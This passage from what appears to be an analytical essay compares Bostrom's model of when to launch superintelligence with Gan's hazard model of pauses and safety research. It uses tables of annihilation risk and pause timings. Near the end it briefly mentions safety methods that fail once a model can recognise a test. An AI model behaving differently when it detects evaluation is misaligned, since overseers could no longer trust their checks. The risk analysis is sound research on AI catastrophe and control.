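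He adopts a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept any risk of annihilation below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

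People can also wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's basic model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while about one person in 40 dies. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, and c = −ln(1 − g), his assumptions imply that people should launch once it has fallen to

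(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (c + 1/40)

The table gives this level for four rates of progress, along with Bostrom's waiting times.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
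| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the risk low enough and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. With no progress, it is best to launch immediately, unless the risk is above 97 percent, in which case it is best never to launch.

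Bostrom divides the future into phases with different rates of safety progress. He expects most progress to come just after people have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. The rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate this pattern. The table shows one of his scenarios, in which such a system already exists.

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
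|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: first study of the finished system | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c: easy problems used up | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d: basic research | no end | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

Phase 1, the period before the system exists, lasts zero years in this scenario. In other scenarios it lasts 5 to 20 years, with progress of 5 or 10 percent a year.

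In this scenario, waiting stops being worthwhile after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, after 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and after 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. These are mostly the points where one phase ends and a slower one begins. If the death rate doubled during the pause, perhaps because the new AI made war or bioweapons more likely, the 6.3 years would shrink to 2.6. If ordinary medicine nearly eliminated death first, they would grow to 18.

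Someone who starts at 50 percent and follows this advice launches with a 26 percent chance of killing everyone. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations matters, and Bostrom says he has left their interests for later work. Including those interests can make the best wait much longer. Suppose the danger of waiting is a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing the whole future to some other disaster, instead of a 2.5 percent chance of death for each living person. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is then about 29 years instead of eight months.

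How long to wait depends on the speed of safety progress as well as on values. Gan's fitted rate of 8.3 percent a month removes 64 percent of the hazard in a year, close to Bostrom's 70 percent in phase 2a, but Bostrom's rate lasts less than four months, while Gan's never slows. If Gan's rate continued, someone who cared only about living people and faced a 75 percent risk should wait about four years, by which time the risk would be around 2 percent. Four years is far more than the one year the AI Futures Project thinks is available. So for risks as high as 75 percent, even Bostrom's impatient standard supports using the whole year.

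### When to take the time

If companies can delay by only a year, the timing of that delay matters. The AI Futures Project wants serious restraint to begin around the time AI can automate software engineering, but says extra time is worth most late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with the research. It criticises fixed shares of compute because they add most of the extra time too early. Bostrom advises getting to a launchable system quickly and then pausing. In one scenario, where that system is ten years away and the risk is 50 percent, the best course under his model would be to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and go straight to a 1.3-year pause.

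Gan gets the opposite answer. The value of a further month of pause, measured in total hazard removed, is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge that researchers gain in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use. At the start of the takeoff period this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls as the company advances, because less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce and each month of waiting becomes more dangerous. After 15.9 of the 18 months it is negative, and a pause does harm.

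In this scenario, a company that reached a finished system at full speed and then paused would face a state hazard of 0.6 a month. Even with every chip on safety research, the first month of the pause would carry a chance of catastrophe of over 40 percent. Bostrom assumes that people can contain the system while they study it, so that it is dangerous only once they launch it. If so, moving quickly and then pausing makes sense, but if the danger begins when the system first runs inside the company, as in Gan's model, reaching it quickly is the worst thing to do.

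Gan also tests two reasons for waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, as Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect, and knowledge gained from weak models may lose its value as models improve. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which compute for capability research goes to safety research instead.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in the 75% risk |
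|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | all | 0 | 60 points |
| Tripled | all | 0 | 60 points |
| Unchanged | half | 2.1 | 44 points |
| Tripled | half | 9.2 | 48 points |

Higher productivity alone doesn't justify delaying the pause. A pause at the start already removes 89 percent of all later hazard, so better research can add little. A long wait is best only when both effects operate, and even then it gains just three points over pausing immediately. At full speed, the scenario's hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months, and a pause that starts later can't undo that breach.

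The test is somewhat biased against late pauses because, in the basic scenario, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period but doesn't speed up safety research. Even tripling the speed of safety research would be a cautious assumption compared with the 25-fold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated for algorithmic progress once AI matches the best researchers in every part of the job. If safety research sped up by anything close to that, late months of pause would be worth considerably more, provided the company could survive them.

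The assumption that knowledge carries over matters more. If half of it is lost by the end, the best 12-month pause reduces the risk by 44 points instead of 60, and learning first can't stay within both the ceiling and the delay limit, even at the fitted rate. Gan models the loss as gradual and predictable, but earlier sections described a different kind of failure, in which a method works until a model can recognise the test and then stops working altogether.

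Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that everything researchers learn during the pause is worthless for the strongest models. With a year's pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 15. A longer pause would help if the methods work, but it could never bring the overall chance below about 15 percent. To reduce it further, researchers would have to use some of the extra time to test whether their methods carry over to the strongest models, and to develop others that don't depend on the same assumption.
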